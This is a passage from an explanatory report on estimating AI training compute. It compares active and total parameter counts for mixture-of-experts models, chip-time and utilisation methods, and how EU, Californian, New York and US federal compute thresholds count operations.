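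A token looks only at itself and earlier tokens, so in a text of 4,096 tokens it has about 2,048 partners on average. That makes 30.7 billion FLOP per token. The 36.6 billion parameters in use require 219.8 billion, and the sum is 250.5 billion, which matches the 250 billion that Zhao and colleagues give for texts of this length. Attention therefore explains almost all of the gap between their count and 6ND. (Their table is less convincing elsewhere. It gives 394 billion FLOP per token for a dense model with 72 billion parameters, although six operations per parameter would already make 432 billion.)

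Some engineers count comparisons with all 4,096 tokens, as if each token were also compared with later ones. This doubles the attention part and brings the total to 281 billion. For the same training setup running at the same speed, Zhao and colleagues report 385 TFLOP/s per chip when they count half the comparisons and 432 when they count all of them.

Attention compute per token grows in proportion to the length of the text. At 32,768 tokens it would reach 246 billion FLOP per token, more than the parameters require, and at 131,072 tokens it would be more than four times what the parameters require. DeepSeek trained its model on texts of about these lengths, but only in two short stages after the main run. Microsoft reduced attention compute in MAI-Base-1 by having each token attend to at most 512 earlier tokens in five of every six layers. With texts of 16,384 tokens, attention adds about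 8% to the 6ND estimate, compared with 38% if every layer attended to the whole text.

Definitions of "active" parameters vary most in how they treat the vocabulary embeddings. DeepSeek-V3 has two vocabulary matrices of 0.93 billion parameters each. The input matrix is a lookup table that requires no multiplication, while the output matrix is multiplied in full for every token. Counting both would give 37.6 billion active parameters, and counting neither would give 35.7 billion, a difference of about 5%. MAI-Base-1 uses a single matrix for both purposes, so counting it once is correct.

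Whether to count the vocabulary matrix matters far more in small models. The smallest in Microsoft's series of test models has 365 million active parameters, and 205 million of them (56%) are in the vocabulary matrix. In MAI-Base-1, the share is 4%. Leaving out the matrix, as some researchers do, would miss more than half of the small model's compute but very little of MAI-Base-1's.

**Routers and extra modules.** Routers make up 0.3% of the active parameters in DeepSeek-V3 and 0.4% in MAI-Base-1, and the published counts already include them. Modules used only during training are easier to overlook. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with an extra module that predicts one token further ahead and can be discarded afterwards. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* lists the model at 685 billion parameters rather than 671 billion because it includes this module's 14 billion.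 For each token, the module runs one more layer and a small matrix, and runs the output matrix a second time, which takes about 10 billion FLOP, or 4–5% of the 6ND estimate.

To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results and recalculate them during the backward pass. The 6ND estimate leaves out this repeated work because the mathematics of the model does not require it, even though the chips perform it. Artetxe and colleagues repeat the whole forward pass and include it in their formula, which adds two operations per parameter for a total of eight. Their count therefore has to be reduced by about a quarter to be comparable with a 6ND estimate. DeepSeek repeats only a few small steps, which appear to add around 3%, based on the sizes of the matrices involved.

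**Dropped tokens and padding.** Routers don't spread tokens evenly, and some training programs limit how many tokens each expert can take from a batch. In the models of Artetxe and colleagues, the limit equals the average load. With 5,120 tokens in a batch, two experts per token and 512 experts, each expert has 20 places. If the router sends 26 tokens to one expert, six of them skip it and pass to the next layer unchanged. If it sends 14 to another, six places stay empty, and a program that uses fixed-size blocks fills them with zeros and still multiplies them.

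When the limit equals the average load, there are as many empty places as dropped assignments. The chips then perform as many operations as the formula predicts, but the operations on empty places are useless. A higher limit drops fewer assignments but wastes more operations. With 25 places per expert instead of 20, a program with fixed-size blocks would perform 25% more expert operations than the formula predicts.

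Neither effect should matter much for the two recent models. DeepSeek reports that it dropped no tokens during training, and Microsoft AI switched to a method that drops none after finding that dropping could distort its experiments. Routed experts account for about 55% of the active parameters in DeepSeek-V3, so even if a tenth of their token assignments had been dropped, training compute would have fallen by less than 6%.

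For DeepSeek-V3, adding attention and the extra module to the compute from the parameters gives about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Also counting every possible comparison and the repeated steps would bring the total to 4.4 × 10^24, a third more than the simple estimate. A careful analyst would state which of these the figure includes, but together they change it much less than the choice between active and total parameters does.

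### Guessing at a closed model

Many developers publish neither the total nor the active parameter count. The best-known case is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 without disclosing its size. That July, SemiAnalysis published what it presented as the model's design: 16 experts with about 111 billion parameters each, two of them used per token, and about 55 billion parameters shared by all tokens. It put the training data at around 13 trillion tokens, counting repeated passes over the same text. OpenAI has not confirmed any of these numbers. Repeated passes count towards D because the model does the same arithmetic on each pass.

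If everything else in the leak is right, the estimate depends on how many experts each token uses:

| Experts used per token | Active parameters | 6ND for 13 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 166 billion | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 (as reported) | 277 billion | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| 4 | 499 billion | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| 16 (all of them) | 1,831 billion | 1.4 × 10^26 |

The total parameter count alone is not enough to calculate training compute. The same 1.8 trillion parameters could form eight experts of 222 billion each, and with two in use per token, the compute would be 3.9 × 10^25 instead of 2.2 × 10^25. The ratio of total to active parameters also varies between models. It is about seven in the reported design of GPT-4, 18 in DeepSeek-V3, 28 in MAI-Base-1 and around 125 in the largest model of Artetxe and colleagues. At these ratios, a model with a trillion total parameters could have anywhere from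 8 billion to 150 billion active ones.

Epoch AI uses active parameters when it applies the formula to a mixture-of-experts model. It estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is close to the result for two experts per token. This agreement only weakly supports the leaked design, because Epoch AI also had no official figures. Training compute can also be estimated without a parameter count, from the number of chips and the length of the training run, but for GPT-4 those details come from leaks too.

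## What goes wrong when training compute is estimated from chips and time?

Analysts can estimate training compute without a parameter count if they know which chips a developer used and for how long:

training compute = number of chips × seconds × peak rate × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that goes into operations the model needs. The usual mistake is to combine a peak rate and a utilisation figure that follow different conventions. Engineers normally state utilisation relative to a dense peak rate, so multiplying it by a sparse rate doubles the estimate. If the peak rate is also for the wrong precision, the estimate can be four times too high, as it would be for DeepSeek-V3.

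### Matching the utilisation to the peak rate

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains the methods behind its database of models, applies the formula to an image model from 2020. The developer reported about 2,500 days of work by V100 chips, which have a 16-bit peak of 125 TFLOP/s. With an assumed utilisation of 30%, the estimate is

2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10^12 × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

The V100 has no sparse mode, so there was only one 16-bit peak for its matrix units. On later chips there are two. Imagine a chip with a dense rate of 1,000 TFLOP/s and a sparse rate of 2,000 that does 400 TFLOP/s of useful work during training. Its utilisation is 40% of the dense rate or 20% of the sparse rate, and only the matching pairs give the right speed:

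| Peak rate used | With 40% utilisation | With 20% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, 1,000 TFLOP/s | 400 | 200 |
| Sparse, 2,000 TFLOP/s | 800 | 400 |

Engineers usually follow a definition popularised by Google's paper on its language model PaLM. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives it as the number of tokens processed per second, divided by the number the chips could process at their peak,

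P ÷ (6N + 12LHQT).

P is the peak rate and N is the number of parameters. The second term is the work of comparing tokens in attention, for L layers with H heads of size Q and texts of T tokens. The program printed with the formula sets P to the dense 16-bit rate, which is 312 TFLOP/s for the A100 and 989.4 TFLOP/s for the H100.

The H100's data sheet lists only sparse rates, so an analyst who copies its 16-bit figure and assumes a typical utilisation will get an estimate twice as high as it should be. Epoch AI warned about the same problem with the A100, whose asterisked figures assume sparsity.

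Calculating a chip's peak speed from its design can also give a slightly wrong result if the calculation uses the wrong clock speed. In the NVIDIA study *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) point out that the H100's matrix units run at no more than 1.83 billion ticks per second at 16 bits, while the rest of the processor can reach 1.98 billion. The lower clock speed gives the official peak of 989 TFLOP/s, while the higher one would give about 1,070, which is 8% too high.

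### DeepSeek-V3's chip-hours

DeepSeek reports that pre-training, the main stage of training, took 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips but the same 8-bit and 16-bit speeds. Measurements by Zhao and colleagues support the figure, showing that DeepSeek processed 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54.25 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours.

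The reported hours come to 9.59 × 10^9 chip-seconds. The table compares three peak rates with the estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP from active parameters:

| Peak rate | TFLOP/s | FLOP if always at peak | Utilisation implied by 3.3 × 10^24 | Estimate with 35% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit dense | 989 | 9.5 × 10^24 | 35% | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 8-bit dense | 1,979 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 17% | 6.6 × 10^24 |
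| 8-bit sparse | 3,958 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 9% | 1.3 × 10^25 |

Each utilisation is correct for its own row. The last column applies the first row's 35% to all three rows. With the 8-bit sparse rate, this gives 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is four times the correct figure and above the 10^25 at which European oversight begins. Sparsity and precision each contribute a factor of two to the error.

The precision error is easier to make, because DeepSeek performed most of its matrix multiplications at 8 bits. An analyst could reasonably choose the 8-bit dense rate and assume the 30–50% utilisation that Epoch AI considers typical of large training runs. But Zhao and colleagues calculate utilisation against the 16-bit rate. They report 38.9% when they count each token's comparisons with earlier tokens only, and 43.7% when they include comparisons with the whole text. Both figures are higher than the 35%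 estimated from parameters, because that estimate leaves out attention comparisons.

DeepSeek's operation count for the whole run, 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, is also 39% of what the chips could have performed in the reported hours at their 16-bit dense peak. The hours, tokens, measured speed and operation count therefore agree closely. All four figures come from DeepSeek, so an outsider can confirm only that they are consistent with each other.

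No single peak rate is quite right for a run that mixes precisions. Pedersen and colleagues calculate a blended peak by dividing the total operations by the time they would take if each ran at the peak rate for its precision. DeepSeek kept the attention comparisons and the output matrix at higher precision. If these count as 16-bit work, each token takes about 36 billion FLOP at 16 bits and 214 billion at 8 bits. The blended dense peak is then about 1,730 TFLOP/s, and the measured 385 TFLOP/s is 22% of it. This is a fairer measure of how well DeepSeek used the hardware than 39%, but either percentage gives the right compute if multiplied by the peak it was calculated from.

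Waiting and communication accounted for much of the unused capacity. Each training step took 19.9 seconds, and chips spent about two of those seconds waiting for work from other chips. DeepSeek also assigned up to 20 of each chip's 132 processors to sending and receiving data.

The chip-hours and tokens must also cover the same stages of training. DeepSeek's total of 2.788 million chip-hours includes 119,000 for training on longer texts and 5,000 for later refinement. Dividing pre-training operations by this total would lower the implied utilisation from 35% to 33%.

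### Counting only the chosen experts

For a mixture-of-experts model, the operations used to calculate utilisation should include only the experts that each token passes through. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *MoE-CAP*, a benchmark for running such models, call this sparse model FLOPS utilisation:

S-MFU = tokens per second × FLOP per token ÷ peak rate.

For each layer with experts, they count

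FLOP per token = F_attn + 2N_router + 2k × N_expert.

F_attn is the number of operations used for attention, N_router the number of parameters in the router, N_expert the number in one expert, and k the number of experts used, including any shared ones. "Sparse" here means that only some of the experts are used. The benchmark covers only inference, so the formula has two operations per parameter instead of six.

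Jiang and colleagues show how inflated the ordinary measure can be if it counts every expert. If a token uses one of three experts, the result for that part of the model is three times the correct value. If it uses two of the three, one of them shared, the result is 1.5 times the correct value.

Counting all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters would put its utilisation at more than 600% of the 16-bit dense peak, an obvious error. Smaller errors are harder to spot. In the toy layer with eight experts, counting all of them triples the operations, so a true utilisation of 15% would appear as a plausible 45%. The utilisation tool in *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI computing systems, could make this mistake because, for one kind of performance log, it uses the total parameter count when the active count is missing.

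A large batch uses more of a model's parameters than a single token does, which can also mislead someone estimating compute. Jiang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, which has the same design as DeepSeek-V3, used 18% of its parameters to process eight requests together, compared with 5.5% for a single token. Training batches are far larger, so nearly all the experts are in use at any moment, but the number of operations per token stays the same.

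Even a program that counts the right number of experts can get their size wrong. Pedersen and colleagues examined a training job on 288 chips whose utilisation had been reported as 54.27%, apparently one of the best at NVIDIA. The model shortened each token's list from 2,048 numbers to 512 before passing it to the experts, but the program counted operations as if the experts worked on the full list, which roughly tripled the total. The corrected utilisation was 18.45%. The peak rate, 989 TFLOP/s, was right, so the whole error came from the operation count. A compute estimate based on the job's chip-hours and the original utilisation would have been about three times too high.

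The same study found a second miscount in models that mixed several kinds of layer. The program treated every layer as ordinary attention plus a dense feed-forward part and reported 24.5%, while measurements from the chips indicated 15.6%.

### Operations needed and operations performed

When a training program repeats the whole forward pass to save memory, the chips perform eight operations per parameter instead of six, a third more than the model needs.

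Model utilisation, the kind used so far, counts only the operations the model needs, while hardware utilisation counts all operations the chips perform, including repeated ones. If a chip with a peak of 1,000 TFLOP/s performs 400 TFLOP/s and a quarter of that is repeated work, its hardware utilisation is 40% and its model utilisation is 30%. A compute estimate is comparable with 6ND only if it uses the 30% figure.

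Pedersen and colleagues saw the difference in an 8-billion-parameter model for generating images and videos. The training program calculated a utilisation of 26%, while measurements from the chips gave 34%. The program had left out the repeated forward pass, and including it raised the 26% to 33%. The original 26% was a reasonable model utilisation, and the higher figures measure how busy the chips were.

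Their method of measuring hardware utilisation doesn't require knowledge of the model. It multiplies the share of clock ticks in which the matrix units are active by the chip's actual clock speed as a share of its maximum. If the matrix units are active in half the ticks and the chip runs at 80% of its maximum clock speed, utilisation is 40%. The method is good at exposing miscounts like the one on 288 chips, but it also counts the zeros that programs add to fill up blocks. For large matrices with convenient dimensions, this padding increased the number of operations by 2–3% on average and by up to 9%.

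Pedersen and colleagues compared the utilisation reported by training programs with the utilisation measured on the chips for 608 training jobs on H100s in August and September 2025. The averages were almost identical, at 25.1% reported and 25.0% measured, but the two figures differed by more than ten percentage points in about a fifth of the jobs. An average over many jobs is therefore more reliable than the reported utilisation of any one job.

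### Utilisation in recent training runs

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives unusually complete figures for a mixture-of-experts model developed by Reflection, which has 501.3 billion parameters, 23.4 billion of them active. Reflection counts six operations per active parameter, leaves out recomputation and uses a dense 16-bit peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s for its B300 chips. Utilisation was 21% in steady running and 18% on average. The average is the right figure for estimates based on the full length of a run, because those hours include slow periods and interruptions.

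Utilisation fell to 13.7% in midtraining, a later stage that prepared the model for long texts. Part of the drop may be due to the counting method, since six operations per parameter doesn't include attention, which takes more work on long texts.

NVIDIA reports a record speed of 1,648 TFLOP/s per chip for training DeepSeek-V3 on 256 chips in its GB300 racks, up from 606 on the earlier GB200. NVIDIA doesn't state a peak rate or a utilisation, and the utilisation depends on which peak rate is used. The reported speed is 66% of the dense 16-bit rate, 33% of the dense 8-bit rate and 16% of the sparse 8-bit rate.

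At the other extreme, *EvoSkillRec* (2026) measured a model for ranking recommendations running at 1.43% of the dense 16-bit peak of A800 chips. Each chip processed 8,192 examples in 107.5 milliseconds, at 58.67 million FLOP per example, or 4.5 TFLOP/s. Models of this kind consist mostly of lookup tables, which need little arithmetic.

The table puts these figures on a dense 16-bit basis, even where the chips did some of the work at lower precision:

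| Training run or test | Chip | Useful TFLOP/s per chip | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, parameters only | H800 | 343 | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3, with attention | H800 | 385 | 39% |
| Beam, average | B300 | 405 | 18% |
| Beam, midtraining | B300 | 308 | 14% |
| Average of 608 jobs at NVIDIA | H100 | 248 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3, NVIDIA's record | GB300 | 1,648 | 66% |
| Recommendation model | A800 | 4.5 | 1.4% |

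Assuming 40% utilisation would overestimate Beam's pre-training compute by a factor of 2.2. Assuming even 30% would overestimate the recommendation model's compute by a factor of 21.

Beam's chips did slightly more useful work per second than DeepSeek's, but their peak was more than twice as high, so their utilisation was much lower. The two models and their software differ in many ways, but it is reasonable to expect lower utilisation on faster chips, because memory and communication don't speed up as much as arithmetic. Lower precision has a similar effect. PyTorch's *Enabling Up to 41% Faster Pre-training* describes tests of DeepSeek-V3 on Blackwell chips, where an 8-bit format offers up to twice the 16-bit peak. Training sped up by at most 41%, even with better communication software. With that speedup, a run that had used 40% of the 16-bit peak would use about 28% of the 8-bit peak.

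Utilisation can change even when training speed stays the same. During a run on 6,144 chips, engineers at NVIDIA sometimes switched from a mix of 4, 8 and 16 bits to 16 bits alone. Pedersen and colleagues found that useful operations per second stayed roughly constant, but utilisation rose because it was calculated against a lower peak rate.

Utilisation depends on software as much as on the chip, so an analyst can't infer it from the model and the chip alone. NVIDIA says that six months of improvements to one training framework, JAX, made DeepSeek-V3 training nearly ten times as fast on 256 chips, reaching 1,025 TFLOP/s per chip. That is a rise from about 4% to 41% of the dense 16-bit peak on the same hardware.

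Reinforcement learning also makes these estimates less reliable, because much of its chip time goes into generating text. Beam's pre-training on 23.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND formula, or around 2.3 million chip-hours at 18% utilisation. Reflection then used 10,500 GB300 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning. If all of them ran throughout, they used 7.1 million chip-hours, about three times as many as pre-training. Generating text is often limited by memory, so applying the pre-training utilisation to these hours could greatly overstate the number of operations.

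### How much uncertainty to allow

Epoch AI prefers to count operations from a model's design when it can, because estimates from chips and time usually depend on an assumed utilisation. It labels an estimate "Confident" if it is 90% sure that the true value is within a factor of three. An estimate for a language model can qualify if the only assumption is a utilisation between 30% and 50%.

When the precision is also unknown, the range has to be wider. Epoch AI's example is MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on one V100. Its developers didn't report the precision or whether they used the chip's matrix units, and these details could change the estimate by a factor of four. Epoch AI allows a factor of ten in such cases, and about 31 when the chips and training time are guesses, as they are for GPT-4.

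These ranges allow for missing information, and a mismatched peak rate adds further error. Using the 8-bit sparse rate makes the DeepSeek-V3 estimate four times too high, which would put the true value outside the "Confident" range even though DeepSeek published its chip type, hours and precision.

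## How do laws with compute thresholds count operations?

Most of these laws set a threshold number of operations but no method for counting them. The European Union has published detailed guidance on estimating training compute, while California and New York leave the method to developers. None of the three has a rule for sparse arithmetic or for mixture-of-experts models. The gap matters for DeepSeek-V3 and MAI-Base-1, which are below every threshold if only active parameters are counted but above at least one if all parameters are.

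### The European threshold

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the EU's Joint Research Centre.

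The European Commission (2025) explained how to estimate training compute in an annex to its guidelines for developers. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers may use any method that they believe is accurate to within 30%, and the annex describes two. One is the calculation from chips and time,

C = N × L × H × U,

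for N chips, L seconds, a "peak theoretical performance" of H and an average utilisation of U. The other multiplies the number of training passes by the operations performed in one full pass, forward and backward. For "some dense large language models", the annex shortens this to C ≈ 6PD, where P is the total number of parameters and D the number of tokens.

The guidelines count every operation equally regardless of precision, so a 4-bit multiplication counts as much as a 16-bit one. Moving a training run from 16 bits to 8 may halve the time it takes, but it doesn't change how many operations count toward the 10^25 threshold. Export rules, by contrast, use TPP, which multiplies each operation by its bit length.

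The annex doesn't specify whether H is a dense or a sparse rate. Its worked examples point to the dense one. For a language model trained for 370,000 hours on H100s, the Commission takes a peak of 989 TFLOP/s and a utilisation of 50%:

370,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 = 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

For an image model trained on A100s, it uses 300 TFLOP/s, close to that chip's dense peak of 312. But it doesn't specify whether "peak theoretical performance" means the dense or sparse figure, so a developer could also use the H100's printed 1,979 TFLOP/s and, with the same 50% utilisation, report twice as much compute as the dense figure would give. The omission doesn't affect developers who measure their utilisation against the same peak, but those who assume a typical utilisation could report the wrong total.

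### Experts and skipped multiplications in the EU

The annex restricts the 6PD formula to dense models, so the developer of a mixture-of-experts model must use the general rule, which counts the operations performed in a full pass. Chips don't run the experts that the router doesn't select, so this rule implies counting only active parameters. But the Commission never states this, and someone who applied 6PD to DeepSeek-V3 using total parameters would get 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

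Under the same wording, operations skipped through 2:4 sparsity probably don't count, because the chip doesn't perform them. Suppose a developer trained a dense model with half its weights held at zero, and only the forward pass could use the pattern. The forward pass would take one operation per parameter per token instead of two, reducing the total from 6PD to 5PD. A run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP by the usual formula would then count as 9.2 × 10^24, just below the threshold. Hardly anyone trains large models this way, so the question is still mostly theoretical.

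The annex also appears to contain an error. A footnote limits 6PD to "large" models, meaning those with far more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. For an input of 4,096 tokens, that is 341 parameters, which every language model exceeds. The Commission probably meant the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, not the number of parameters. In a standard layer, comparing tokens increases the work by a fraction of about s/(12h), where s is the number of tokens in the input and h is the length of that list. The increase is negligible if h is much larger than s/12.

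### What belongs to a training run

The threshold applies to "cumulative" compute, and a recital of the AI Act names pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as parts of it. The Commission generally counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 text samples and trains on the best ten, the total includes the compute for all 100, unless the data are publicly accessible. If a developer starts from existing weights or merges several models, the compute that produced those weights counts too.

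Developers may leave out evaluations, failed experiments, research whose only product is what the staff learned, and the training of helper models such as those that score answers. They may also leave out the training of a parent model whose outputs teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation. Suppose that a parent with 100 billion active parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, writes a trillion tokens of private text for a student with 10 billion parameters:

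| Step | FLOP | Counts towards the student? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the parent | 1.2 × 10^25 | No |
| Generating the text | 2 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Training the student on it | 6 × 10^22 | Yes |

The student's total is 2.6 × 10^23 operations, most of them from writing the text. This total excludes the parent's training, which took 46 times as many.

The count also excludes the repeated forward passes that some programs run to save memory, so U has to be model utilisation, not hardware utilisation. The annex calls it only "GPU utilisation", and a developer who read that figure from the chips' own counters could overstate the operations by up to a third.

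The 30% margin covers most of the finer choices about what to count. For DeepSeek-V3, adding attention and the extra prediction module raises the estimate by 18%, from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP. But the margin leaves some doubt close to the threshold, since a reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP could mean anything from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to foundation models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". According to the text in *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Because integer operations count, developers can't avoid the law by training with whole numbers. The definition doesn't weight operations by precision, so an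 8-bit operation presumably counts as one operation, as in Europe.

The definition has no formula, no margin of error and no rule for idle experts or skipped multiplications. Read literally, "trained using" a quantity of operations means the operations that the chips carried out. That count excludes idle experts and skipped zeros but includes the repeated forward passes that the EU excludes. A run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP by the 6ND formula would rise to 1.07 × 10^26, crossing California's threshold, if the program repeated every forward pass to save memory. A court or regulator might well prefer the narrower count that leaves out repeated passes, but the definition doesn't require it. It is also unclear whether the "original training run" includes generating synthetic data.

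California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definitions by January 2027 and every year after. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A rule on how to count a model's experts would help with all three.

New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the amendments' effective date. Hochul had complained that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended definition, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), matches California's almost word for word, so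 it is no more specific about how to count operations. The state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the act, so it could probably issue a counting method without new legislation.

The original bill, as the New York State Senate published it, also required a compute cost of more than $100 million and covered models distilled from a frontier model. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that the final law follows California's definition instead. Under the cost test, whether a model was covered could have depended on numerical precision. At 40% of the H100's dense 16-bit peak, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours, or $140 million at an assumed price of two dollars an hour. At 40% of the 8-bit peak, the same number of operations would cost $70 million, and the model would not have been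 covered.

### Bills in Congress

Federal bills use the same number. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets the threshold at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it. Its definition doesn't give a counting method either. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, among the sponsors, and shows that the bill was referred to committee on 23 July. The bill had not become law by early December, and Trahan had put forward a revised version.

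The July text would let an Under Secretary of Commerce raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, with a review at least every two years. The official would have to consider advances in the efficiency of algorithms. This is odd, because such advances let developers reach the same capabilities with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

A draft called the Great American AI Act also uses 10^26, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. So does a 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the Senate bill would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, which Congress would have to approve by joint resolution.

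The table compares the European rules with the wording that California, New York and the July text of the FRONTIER Act share:

| Question | EU | California, New York, FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| Do operations at all precisions count equally? | Yes | Presumably, as no weights are given |
| Do skipped multiplications count? | Not stated | Not stated |
| Do idle experts count? | Not stated, but the general rule excludes them | Not stated |
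| Does reinforcement learning count? | Yes | Yes |
| Does generating private synthetic data count? | Yes | Not stated |
| Do repeated forward passes count? | No | Not stated |
| Margin of error | 30% | None |

### The cluster threshold of 2023

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for models. It also required companies to report computing clusters with a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

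The order didn't state a precision or mention sparsity, so the number of chips it allowed depends on which line of the data sheet one reads:

| Peak rate of an H100 | TFLOP/s | H100s needed for 10^20 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit dense | 989 | 101,000 |
| 16-bit sparse, or 8-bit dense | 1,979 | 51,000 |
| 8-bit sparse | 3,958 | 25,000 |

Erben and colleagues describe xAI's Memphis cluster as the first to reach 100,000 H100s, in July 2024. Its dense 16-bit peak was 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second, about 1% below the first of these thresholds. Its sparse 8-bit peak was almost four times that threshold.

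A dense rate is the more sensible reading, because the order referred to capacity for training AI and 2:4 sparsity helps little with training, although the words "theoretical maximum" suggest the highest rate on the data sheet. Even using dense rates, the threshold could mean 101,000 H100s at 16 bits or 51,000 at 8 bits. The gap is wider with the newer Rubin chips, of which a cluster would need 25,000 by the dense 16-bit rate, about 2,900 by the dense 4-bit rate and 2,000 by the sparse one. Stating the threshold in TPP would have reduced the problem. A limit of 1.6 billion, which is 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits, allows about 101,000 H100s by either the 8-bit or the 16-bit dense rate.

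In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule based on the order that would require regular reporting, but it never finalized the rule. The proposal kept the 10^20 threshold for clusters and appears to have specified that the rate should exclude sparsity. If so, it ruled out the lowest of the three chip counts but didn't specify whether to use the 8-bit or 16-bit rate.

The two thresholds roughly matched. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or 11.6 days, and at 40% utilisation it would take 29 days. But a cluster of 25,000 H100s, which met the threshold only if counted at its 8-bit sparse rate, would need 116 days at 40% of its dense 16-bit peak. The choice of rate therefore decided whether the rule covered only clusters that could train a reportable model in about a month, or also those that would need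 almost four months.

A third measure, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), applied the threshold of 10^26 operations to exports. It created entry 4E091 of the control list for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The bureau reasoned that weights are much harder to reproduce than a model's design, which is often public or easy to reconstruct. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the framework. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule removed the entry.

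### Which models cross the lines

Four mixture-of-experts models from the earlier sections show how much the choice between active and total parameters affects the legal result. The figures for MAI-Base-1 include Microsoft's second training phase, and those for GPT-4 rely on its leaked design.

| Model | FLOP from active parameters | Thresholds crossed | FLOP from total parameters | Thresholds crossed |
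|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | None | 6.0 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Beam | 3.3 × 10^24 | None | 7.2 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| MAI-Base-1 | 7.0 × 10^24 | None | 1.9 × 10^26 | 10^25 and 10^26 |
| GPT-4 | 2.2 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 10^25 and 10^26 |

Only GPT-4 crosses a threshold when operations are counted correctly. The other three cross one if the count includes idle experts. A mismatched chip rate, as in the earlier DeepSeek-V3 example, can also push a count over a threshold.

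Later training could bring some of these models closer to 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of the training compute for R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on DeepSeek-V3, came after pre-training. If pre-training, the other 80%, took 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the total is 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the European threshold.

MAI-Base-1 is closer to the threshold. Its pre-training took about 7.6 × 10^24 operations, including about 8% more for attention, which leaves 2.4 × 10^24 below the 10^25 threshold for the reinforcement learning that turned it into MAI-Thinking-1. At eight operations per active parameter to generate a token and train on it, about 8.6 trillion tokens would use up the remainder, which is more than a quarter of the number in the main training phase. The operations used to generate private synthetic data would also count.

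### Proposals for counting rules

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, published guidance on measuring training compute in 2024. Erben and colleagues treat it as a baseline with industry support and add rules for the EU's broader idea of cumulative compute. Their study doesn't represent the Commission's position, but it covers the two cases that the official guidelines leave out. They recommend that developers count only the experts in use for mixture-of-experts models and only operations on nonzero weights for 2:4 sparsity.

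The first rule is right and easy to apply. A calculation from chips and time follows it automatically, because inactive experts perform no operations. Erben and colleagues prefer this method for regulators partly for that reason and partly because it reveals less about a model's design.

For calculations from chips and time, Erben and colleagues tell developers using 2:4 sparsity to substitute the corresponding peak rate, which most would take to mean the sparse one. The result matches a count based on non-zero weights only if the developer also leaves skipped operations out of the utilisation. For example, a chip might have a dense peak of 1,000 TFLOP/s and a sparse peak of 2,000 TFLOP/s. While running a pruned layer, it carries out 400 trillion operations per second and skips another 400 trillion. Counting only non-zero weights gives 400 TFLOP/s. A program that uses the usual 2MNK formula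 includes the skipped operations, so it reports 800 TFLOP/s, or 40% of the sparse peak, and multiplying the sparse peak by that utilisation gives 800 again. Leaving out the skipped operations lowers the utilisation to 20%, which gives 400 TFLOP/s.

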